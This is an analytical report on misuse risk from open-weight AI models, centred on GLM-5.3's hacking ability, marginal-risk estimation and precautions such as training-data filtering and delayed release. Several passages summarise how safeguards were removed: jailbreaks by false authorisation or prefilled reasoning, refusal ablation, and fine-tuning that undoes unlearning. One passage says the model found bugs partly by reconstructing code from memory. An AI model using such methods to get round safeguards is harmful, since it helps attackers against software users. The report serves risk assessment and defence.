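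The maximum capability that people can get from the weights also tends to rise after release, because people invent better training methods, publish useful data and build better tools for models to use, and the same budget buys more computing power. A developer who tests only the base model, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gets an especially low estimate of that maximum because almost any later training could improve on the result.

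In August 2026, for example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than eight weeks after GLM-5.2. The launch post begins, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3" (quoted in Nathan Lambert, 2026, *How Chinese Labs Keep Stride with the Frontier*). Z.ai's model card also states that the two models share a base model and that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training.

| Test | What it covers | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
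|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering known bugs in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards exploiting 41 bugs in a browser's JavaScript engine | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | Exploits completed, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | Exploits completed, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Difficult command-line work | 4.6 | 28.3 |
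| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming tasks | 19.4 | 42.5 |

GLM-5.3 improved most at exploitation, which means turning a flaw into control of a system. With two hours per task, it completed more than three times as many exploits as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. CyberGym requires only an input that triggers a known bug, as the Italian company noze explains in *New Post-Training and Cyber Benchmarks* (2026), and GLM-5.2 was already good at that. A tester who relied on CyberGym would have seen a modest improvement and missed the larger one in exploitation.

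Z.ai seems to have been surprised too. Its model card calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as post-training grew. But the ability was partly intended. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had the model practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's cybersecurity training, by contrast, achieved almost nothing. The two companies started from different models, but gpt-oss's failures suggest that the range of training tasks also mattered. The model managed its time badly and didn't stick with a plan, and training on a few hundred security puzzles did little to change that. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on a much wider range of tasks, and it improved greatly at long programming jobs as well as at hacking. If a general lack of persistence was what limited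 gpt-oss, an adversary might make a model much more dangerous through training that has little to do with security. A worst-case test that uses only security exercises could miss that risk.

GLM-5.3 shows that the base model it shares with GLM-5.2 had the potential all along, and that tests of GLM-5.2 in June would have badly underestimated it. It doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could have made the same improvement. Z.ai has experienced researchers and a great deal of computing power, and in its launch post it attributes the gains to more training environments, more diverse tasks and more computation. Expertise may become less of an obstacle as AI agents learn to do the training. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can improve another model through post-training, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, up from GLM-5.2's 31.7.

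### Which developers publish such tests

Very few developers had followed OpenAI's example by late 2025. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

A review of technical reports covered ten language models released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations as of 15 October. These included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Six of the reports mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss covered tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. None of the reports on six image and video generators covered such tests, even though people commonly use those models to make deepfakes.

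The researchers caution that developers may have done work they didn't report. They also chose the ten language models by popularity, so the sample includes some small models and leaves out Kimi K2. Still, hospitals, regulators and rival developers have to rely on the reports. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an ordinary evaluation.

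The survey predates the main releases of 2026. Z.ai used the two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen its safety controls, and let selected security partners try the model first. That is more caution than most developers showed in 2025, but the model card gives scores only for the model as Z.ai trained it, not for a version that someone has tried to make more dangerous. Outside assessors have examined Kimi K3's hacking ability, but their results don't show what Moonshot itself tested before release. We therefore don't know whether gpt-oss is still the only open-weight model whose developer tested such a version before release.

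Cost is a poor reason for developers not to publish how a model scores with its safeguards removed. FAR.AI removed the safeguards from models of up to 70 billion parameters on a single server with eight processors, and its software is free. Larger models need more hardware, but a company that has just trained one already has it. Cost may explain why developers don't repeat OpenAI's whole exercise, since few can spend millions of dollars attacking their own model.

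## From capability to real-world misuse risk

A worst-case test shows what a capable adversary could get the weights to do. How much harm follows also depends on how many people try to misuse them, what those people could have done with other tools, and how well their targets can defend themselves.

Most tests also cover only part of a crime. Suppose a ransomware gang has to break into a company's network, spread through it unnoticed and then make the company pay, with chances of 40%, 50% and 25% at the three stages. It would succeed in 5% of attacks. A model that raised the chance of a break-in from 40% to 80% would double the gang's success rate to 10%. But another gang might already get in 80% of the time with stolen passwords, and the model would save it some time and money at most. The model's score on a hacking benchmark would be the same in both cases.

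### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that assessors should focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do. It sets out six steps for assessing this risk. The list below applies them to phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

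1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. "Fraud" is too vague, but a gang that sends fake bank emails to pensioners is specific enough to study.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Criminals sent phishing emails in bulk long before language models could write them.
3. Establish what defences exist without open models. Spam filters, browser warnings and banks' checks on unusual payments all stop some attacks.
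4. Look for evidence of marginal risk by comparing what the gang can do with an open model and with the alternatives, such as templates, hired writers or a closed chatbot.
5. Work out how easily people can defend against the new risk. Recipients may find fluent emails harder to spot, but a filter that checks the sender's address works as well as before.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that others can see where they disagree.

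Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier misuse studies against these steps and concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Some disagreements arose because researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models had added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, which are hard to defend against, but that open models had at that point added little to the risk from automated discovery of software flaws. The judgement about software flaws is now out of date because it predates models that can build a working attack on their own.

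### Putting numbers on added harm

The framework doesn't require a single figure, but a formula makes it easier to see which facts matter. For each group of actors, let *N* be the number of attempts in a year, *p*₀ the chance of success with the best alternative, *p*₁ the chance with the newly released model, and *H* the average harm from a success. Adding up the groups gives

added expected harm = Σ *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

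| Invented figures | Fraudsters | Ransomware gangs | State-backed teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Success with the best alternative | 2% | 10% | 60% |
| Success with the released model | 2.5% | 13% | 61% |
| Harm per success | $5,000 | $2 million | $50 million |
| **Added harm per year** | **$250,000** | **$24 million** | **$10 million** |

The total is $34.25 million a year. The fraudsters make 96% of the attempts but account for less than 1% of the added harm.

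This version of the formula assumes the release doesn't change how often people try. If attacks become cheaper or need less skill, attempts may rise from *N*₀ to *N*₁, and each group's added harm becomes (*N*₁ × *p*₁ − *N*₀ × *p*₀) × *H*. Suppose the ransomware gangs go from 400 attempts to 600. Their expected harm rises from $80 million to $156 million, so the release adds $76 million instead of $24 million. More than two-thirds of that $76 million comes from the extra attempts. If the gangs gave up other crimes to make time for these attempts, an assessor should subtract the harm those crimes would have done.

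Added harm can also be negative. If companies use the same model to find and fix their own flaws, the gangs' success rate might fall to 9%, and the release would prevent $8 million of harm a year. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. AI that helps with social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) has been widely available for a few years without transforming how attackers work.

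Saxe also argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. If so, *p*₀ is close to 100% for such teams and a model can hardly improve their chances, but it could still let them attack more targets. A test that reports only a success rate would not measure that increase.

Tests supply some of the inputs, and assessors have to estimate or guess the rest.

| Input | What tests can supply | What remains uncertain |
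|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Running costs, which affect how many people try | How many people want to, and how many would switch from other crimes |
| Success with the released model | Results on puzzles and simulated targets | Results against real defenders, over a whole crime |
| Success with the best alternative | Scores of rival models on the same test | Which tools each group really has and knows how to use |
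| Harm per success | Almost nothing | The size of the damage, including rare disasters |

If the estimates of the number of attempts, the rise in the success rate and the harm per success could each be three times too high or too low, multiplying them could give an estimate of added harm that is wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Reporting a single precise figure therefore hides how uncertain the estimate is.

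### What GLM-5.3 can do

GLM-5.3 is a good test of the framework, because several organisations have examined its hacking ability and anyone has been able to download it since late August 2026.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model that could autonomously build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. Anthropic restricted the model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, compares the new open-weight model with Mythos Preview.

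Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, summarises the results. On ExploitBench, the test of exploiting browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. These are success rates of 12% and 14%, and chance alone could explain the difference. (Z.ai's score of 54.4 on the same benchmark is much higher, apparently because it gives credit for partial progress.)

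Anthropic also tested the models on 100 tasks chosen at random from an internal benchmark based on bugs in open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In a separate day-long trial that required less than an hour of a human expert's attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser. It combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

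Other testers also found a large advance. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

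The most realistic test, by the research group Epoch AI, exploited the patch gap, which is the time between a developer publishing a fix in its source code and users receiving the update. The published fix gives attackers clues about the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used such clues to compromise all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a malicious page was enough for a Firefox user to lose files. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours.

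The $1,000 figure excludes most of the work. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment for the model. If a criminal spent $100,000 on preparation and then attacked fifty weekly releases at $1,000 each, the average cost would be $3,000 per release. A well-funded gang could afford this, but the cost of preparation alone would deter many others. Spending about $100,000 on Chrome produced no successful attack, though Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might do better.

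### Which alternative to compare it with

GLM-5.3's marginal risk is better judged against the open models criminals could already download and the commercial models they could trick into helping. We can learn little about marginal risk from its striking similarity to Mythos Preview, because criminals couldn't use that model.

By that standard, GLM-5.3 added a lot. GLM-5.2 had never taken full control of a program in Anthropic's test. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, then a leading open-weight model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 didn't reach the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 with safeguards off. The article suggests these early results made the alarm about open-weight models look exaggerated, but within weeks anyone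 could download GLM-5.3, which succeeded on the same benchmark in about one attempt in eight.

K3 failed on ExploitBench but succeeded once against a simulated corporate network, so its failure doesn't show that it is harmless. Breaking into an unguarded network and exploiting a hardened browser require different skills, and a gang that targets badly maintained networks may not need to attack browsers. An assessor therefore has to compare models on the task a particular group wants to carry out.

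Test results may also exaggerate a model's ability to find new flaws. Irregular planted bugs in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, presumably because comparing the altered code with the original reveals the changed line. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models. Memorisation can't explain the Firefox results in the same way, because the targeted versions came out after GLM-5.3 did and the model couldn't have memorised the fixes.

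### How little the safeguards contributed

Anthropic tried three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals. Pretending to be an authorised security tester worked 64% of the time, writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked 92%, and refusal ablation worked every time. Anthropic's first attempt at removing the refusals took about 2,200 hours of processor time, or $4,400. The refusal rate fell from over 90% to about 3% on one public test of harmful requests and to 12% on another, with almost no loss of capability.

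These figures measure willingness to help. The simulated attacks in the safeguard test didn't execute any code, as Blanco notes, so the results don't show how often a real attack would have succeeded.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors, and report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. This conclusion overstates the role of the safeguards. Claude's advantage comes partly from its private weights, which outsiders can't edit. Stricter refusals in GLM-5.3 might have defeated the false claim of authorisation, but anyone with $4,400 and the necessary skill could still have used ablation.

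Most people wouldn't need to pay that. According to Anthropic, within days of the release several developers published versions with the refusals removed. Counting these derivatives would show how many ready-made options a malicious actor has, but it is a poor measure of the number of attackers, because researchers and hobbyists also download them and a single private copy could serve a gang.

### Lambert's reply

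More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. In a 6 October post, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. There would have been more attacks, but this would have looked like an acceleration rather than a step change in risk. Lambert treated warnings of unprecedented harm from the current open models as falsifiable predictions and expected them to be wrong.

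The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's main claim, which several independent tests support, was about the capabilities available to attackers, while Lambert's was about harm. GLM-5.3 could make attackers much more capable without causing many serious attacks in its first month, because attackers first have to learn about it, set it up and find a use for it. Saxe similarly argues that what matters is who adopts a capability, how and how fast.

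Some people had predicted serious harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had written in April that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Anthropic's claim is much harder to falsify because it includes no date and describes only what could happen.

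Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so restrictions on open-weight releases would help it. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed the paperwork for its stock market listing a month after the analysis. OpenAI also competes with GLM-5.3, and its president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". These commercial interests are a reason to check both companies' claims rather than dismiss them. CAISI and Epoch AI have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking, so Anthropic's interest matters more when judging its claims about the consequences than its claims about the model's ability.

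Lambert soon became less confident after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks that led people to call the month "Black October". In the follow-up post on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the original argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes the software industry now faced. The post cites Epoch AI's Firefox attack as an example of how much has to go right for an attacker, who even with a working exploit still has to plant a malicious website and get people to visit it.

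Black October doesn't settle the dispute in Anthropic's favour. Defenders were also using AI to look for flaws, so a rise in disclosures could mean they were fixing more flaws. Mowshowitz, who had predicted in April that Mythos Preview would cause chaos in attackers' hands, wrote on 29 October that security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important recent hacks. Mowshowitz therefore saw no major damage so far, but expected it eventually.

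### What missing attribution can show

As of early October, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is reassuring only to the extent that investigators would be likely to notice and report the model's involvement. Someone running the model privately sends no data to Z.ai, and the victim sees the exploit but not the software that wrote it.

Suppose GLM-5.3 contributes to *k* serious attacks, and each has a chance *q* of leading to a public attribution within a month. If the cases are independent, the chance of no attributions is (1 − *q*)^*k*.

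| Invented cases | Chance of attribution per attack | Chance of no attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attacks | 5% | 36% |
| 100 attacks | 5% | 0.6% |
| 100 attacks | 1% | 37% |
| 100 attacks | 0.1% | 90% |

A month without attributions would be strong evidence against a wave of a hundred attacks if investigators identified the model in at least one attack in twenty, but almost no evidence if they identified it in only one in a thousand. Nobody has a good estimate of this rate, *q*, though it is probably low in the first weeks after a release.

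The same problem affects comparisons between open and closed models. Companies that run closed models can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find, as Anthropic has done, but nobody holds equivalent records for downloaded weights. Lambert pointed out that public information implicates closed models in most of the documented attacks involving AI. Criminals might well prefer closed models because these are more capable, but criminals who use them might also be easier to catch.

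The total number of serious attacks is more informative, because attacks can be counted without identifying the model used. If open-weight models had suddenly made crippling attacks easy, hospitals and power companies would have noticed, even without knowing which model was responsible. That hasn't happened, which is good evidence against the most extreme predictions. It is much weaker evidence against, say, a 10% rise in successful ransomware attacks, which normal monthly variation could easily hide.

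### How long open models give defenders

Closed models usually develop dangerous abilities first, so defenders have a chance to prepare before open models catch up. Estimates of how far open models lag in hacking ability vary.

| Estimate | Open models tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
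| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

On UK AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated how far they lag behind closed ones.

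Barry's estimate for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of hacking ability. CAISI put the same model only about four months behind the American frontier. The difference probably reflects the choice of both tests and closed models, so defenders would be wise to plan for the shorter time.

UK AISI also warned that its estimate, which predates GLM-5.3, could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Less than five months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

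A less capable model can still attract attackers because it is cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an average of $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. With $1,000, an attacker could therefore carry out about 3,600 such tasks with DeepSeek or 80 with Claude. Lower prices mainly affect the number of attempts in the formula.

The head start is useful only if defenders get their fixes to users. Epoch AI's experiment turned published fixes into attacks, so when defenders use a restricted model to find thousands of flaws, the fixes they publish may also provide clues to people with an open model. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. They do not say whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

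### Small increments add up

The comparison OpenAI used for gpt-oss can miss risk that builds up over several releases, especially when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and successive open models get each step right 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack rises from 11% to 20%, 35% and 60%. Each improvement adds five points to the success rate on individual steps, but the first adds nine points to the chance of completing the attack and the last adds 25.

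Developers can partly address this problem by reporting both what a release adds to the models available the day before and how much open models have added since a fixed date. The fixed date matters because releases come quickly. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four major releases between February and August 2026 alone: GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that used GLM-5.2 as the baseline in July would have started from a level that closed models had reached only in February.

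### The baseline consists of earlier releases

A related objection is that the existing open models are available because developers chose to publish them. If Z.ai justifies a release by pointing to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Moonshot justifies its next release by pointing to Z.ai's, neither has to take responsibility for the risk they create together.

Suppose two companies are each about to publish similar models. If only one publishes, the expected harm is $100 million, and if both do, it is $105 million. Each company assumes the other will publish anyway, so it estimates that its own release adds only $5 million. Both estimates are correct under that assumption, but the companies could avoid the entire $105 million if neither published.

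The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release one more model can't undo past releases, so it should compare the model with what people can already download. A government considering rules for every developer should use as its baseline a world without any of the releases the rules would prevent. The framework by Kapoor and colleagues starts from the risk and defences that exist without open models, so it is better suited to the government's decision. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, which is closer to the comparison a company needs.

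A rival's planned release belongs in the baseline only if it is likely to happen whatever the company decides. Even then, the harm starts earlier if the company publishes first. If a release adds $30 million of harm a year and a rival would have published an equivalent model four months later, the earlier release adds about $10 million. But if the company's decision prompts the rival to publish, or makes it feel safer about doing so, part of the harm from the rival's model should also count toward the company's release.

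### What evidence would change the estimate

Falsifiable predictions are one way to make disagreements about future harm easier to settle. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

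A prediction about how an attack will happen can be checked only after an attack. Checking it could show whether experts understood the danger correctly. For example, investigators might find that the attackers used a downloaded model with its refusals removed, that they tricked a closed chatbot, or that the model gave them little they couldn't have found elsewhere. Only the first finding would support the view that open weights were essential, and even then, a closed model might have served the attackers just as well.

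Disputes such as the one over GLM-5.3 also need predictions of how much harm will occur and by when. Someone who expects a large effect could predict that successful ransomware attacks will rise by at least half within a year of an open-weight release. If attacks rose by only 5%, the prediction would fail even if nobody knew which models the attackers had used. If attacks doubled, the result would still be ambiguous, because closed models or ordinary changes in crime could have caused the increase.

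Comparing different crimes would help separate these causes. If GLM-5.3 contributed, attacks that exploit flaws revealed by recently published fixes should have increased more than crimes it doesn't make easier, such as the theft of bank cards from letterboxes. The case would be stronger if those attacks increased faster in places where defenders are slow to install updates. Seized computers and rented servers could provide more direct evidence, particularly if investigators routinely recorded which models were on them and what the attackers had asked those models to do.

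## Precautions that still work once base weights are public

A developer has to choose its precautions before it publishes the weights, without knowing who will misuse them. If the release includes a base model, many familiar precautions stop working against malicious actors. The rest must work even if the actor ignores the tuned model, runs the base model privately and refuses to cooperate. A precaution can do this if it is built into the base weights and hard to undo, or if it takes effect before or outside the release.

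| Precaution | Where it acts | Does it still affect a malicious actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training after pretraining | Tuned weights | No, because the actor can use the base model |
| Refusals taught during pretraining | Base weights | Not for long, because further training removes them |
| Content filter supplied with the weights | Software the user runs | No, because the actor can switch it off |
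| Licence that forbids misuse | The user's willingness to comply | Rarely |
| Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining | Base weights | Yes, if the knowledge is costly to restore |
| Withholding or delaying the weights | Before release | Yes, until the actor gets the weights or an equivalent |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Outside the release | Yes, whichever model the actor used |

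Some precautions that fail this test are still useful for other purposes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that filters supplied with a model can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give companies something to build on. Licences are weaker, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

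DNA screening still works once base weights are public, because someone with instructions from an unguarded model still has to obtain the materials. Tse and colleagues list it among the defences that determine how much risk a society can absorb. Screening does not prevent hacking, for which the nearest equivalent is fixing software flaws and installing the updates quickly.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

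An adversary only has to change a model's behaviour back to undo refusal training, but if the model was never trained on text about a subject, the adversary has to teach it that subject. This requires suitable text, enough computing power to train on it, and a way to check that the model has learned the subject correctly.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder this is in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for one model, and for the others they used versions without documents that might teach facts relevant to biological weapons. They didn't train the models to follow instructions, so the results are for base models.

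The filter first checked each document against a list of key terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on biology with potential for misuse. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then judged the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the models.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more specialised material. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of that stage's documents.

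The researchers measured the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on these questions, when random guessing should score 25%, so the researchers excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers found no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

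They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but the same fine-tuning didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

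The attack was large by the standards of earlier research but cheap in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors, or about $70 at $2 per processor-hour, while OpenAI's hypothetical adversary had a budget of more than $1 million. The attackers also used little text. If the documents removed by the strictest filter were of average length, they came to about 42 billion tokens in the main stage, and the attackers put back less than 1% of that amount. An adversary wouldn't need all the removed text, much of which was harmless. The experiment shows that restoring absent knowledge costs much more than removing a refusal, but it doesn't show what a well-funded group could achieve.

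Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An AI agent with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied text, but an attack that combined supplied text with fine-tuning defeated every defence tested.

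The researchers argue that in such cases the model may add little, since a person could use the search tool directly. This argument is strong when the difficulty is finding a fact, but less convincing when it is understanding a paper or combining several papers into a plan, because a model trained well in general biology could help with both. Filtering probably hinders novices most, since they don't know what to look for. A trained biologist can supply the right papers and needs less explanation of them.

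It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to larger models. The researchers trained their models only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on the public WMDP biology test. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters may be better at working out missing facts from related ones. The test is also multiple-choice, so it can't show whether a model could guide someone through practical work.

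### Partial cuts in gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. To test the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests but didn't have the same reduction in biology data. They trained both models not to refuse, and the two did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

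This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*. Suppose that 1,000 documents explain a certain fact and that a model must be trained on 50 of them to learn it. A filter that removes half of the documents leaves 500, which is more than enough, but one that removes 99% leaves only 10. Larger models generally need fewer repetitions, and gpt-oss is about 17 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The comparison with o4-mini is also rough, since the two models may differ in other ways.

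Halving the biology data made little difference, which Wallace and colleagues found reassuring because it suggests that an adversary who trains gpt-oss on more such data may not gain much quickly.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

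The cuts doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still gained 48 percentage points over K3, compared with 57 without the cuts. The cuts may have been enough by Moonshot's own standard, because the company measured a success rate of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, higher than K3.1 Pro's 81%. If the V4.1-Flash figure is right, K3.1 Pro added little on this test to what attackers could already download.

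The 90.5% result also shows what additional training can achieve. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so Moonshot presumably made its cuts during that training. An adversary with similar data and skill might restore the missing 9.5 points. The worst-case score is therefore probably closer to 90.5% than to 81%, and could be higher.

Filtering training data may be harder for hacking than for biological weapons. A developer can leave specialised virology papers out of a general assistant's training data and most users will never notice. But building an exploit draws on ordinary programming, debugging and persistence, which customers want and a coding model needs. Moonshot, for example, advertises K3.1 Pro's score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

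### Safeguards that resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make removing a safeguard closer in effort to retraining the whole model than to light fine-tuning. If it worked reliably, a developer could keep useful knowledge in the weights and still prevent its misuse.

So far, safeguards trained into a model's weights don't reliably survive fine-tuning. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier techniques consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues reach a similar judgement about "unlearning", which is meant to delete knowledge from a finished model. Studies show that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that even training on unrelated examples can bring it back.

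A more radical idea is to train the model so that selected abilities sit in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the public version. The effect is similar to data filtering, but the developer could keep the complete model for trusted users. Researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. Proposed schemes to encrypt the weights, so that a model runs only after authorised decryption, are also untested on frontier models.

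A safeguard has to protect the base weights too, or people can avoid it by using those weights instead. Filtering the pretraining data does this because every version of the model starts from the same pretraining. This is one reason to agree with the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff, who rate data curation as the most important way to reduce a release's risk. To measure that risk, they favour audits with full access to the weights.

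### Choosing what to release, and to whom

A developer can also limit what it publishes or who receives it.

| Choice | Malicious actors it obstructs | Legitimate users who lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only the tuned model | Those who would find the base model easier to adapt | Researchers who study pretraining, and companies that build their own assistants |
| Delay the weights | Everyone without early access, until the weights appear | Few people, if the delay is short |
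| Vetted download | Those who can't pass the checks or find a leaked copy | Individuals and small organisations without credentials |
| Never publish the weights | Everyone except those who steal them or have an equivalent | Anyone who needs to run or modify the model privately |

**Publishing only the tuned model** hinders few people as long as its refusals are easy to remove, and it is more certain to hurt researchers. When Moonshot released its base and tuned checkpoints together in 2025, *Kimi K2* (2025) said this would let the community "explore, refine, and deploy" the technology.

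**Delaying the weights** gives others time to prepare. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August, after missing its original date. After trials by security partners, Z.ai opened access through its own servers before publishing the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI says in ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, as far as they know, this was the first time a Chinese lab publicly gave safety as a reason for delaying a release of weights.

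Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training came with the weights, and Anthropic soon undid it.

Two weeks is also a short time. If a release would cause $30 million of harm a year, postponing it by two weeks avoids only about $1.2 million. The benefit is greater if defenders use the time well, but many companies take longer than two weeks to install an update. Fasano and colleagues point out that the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of several months.

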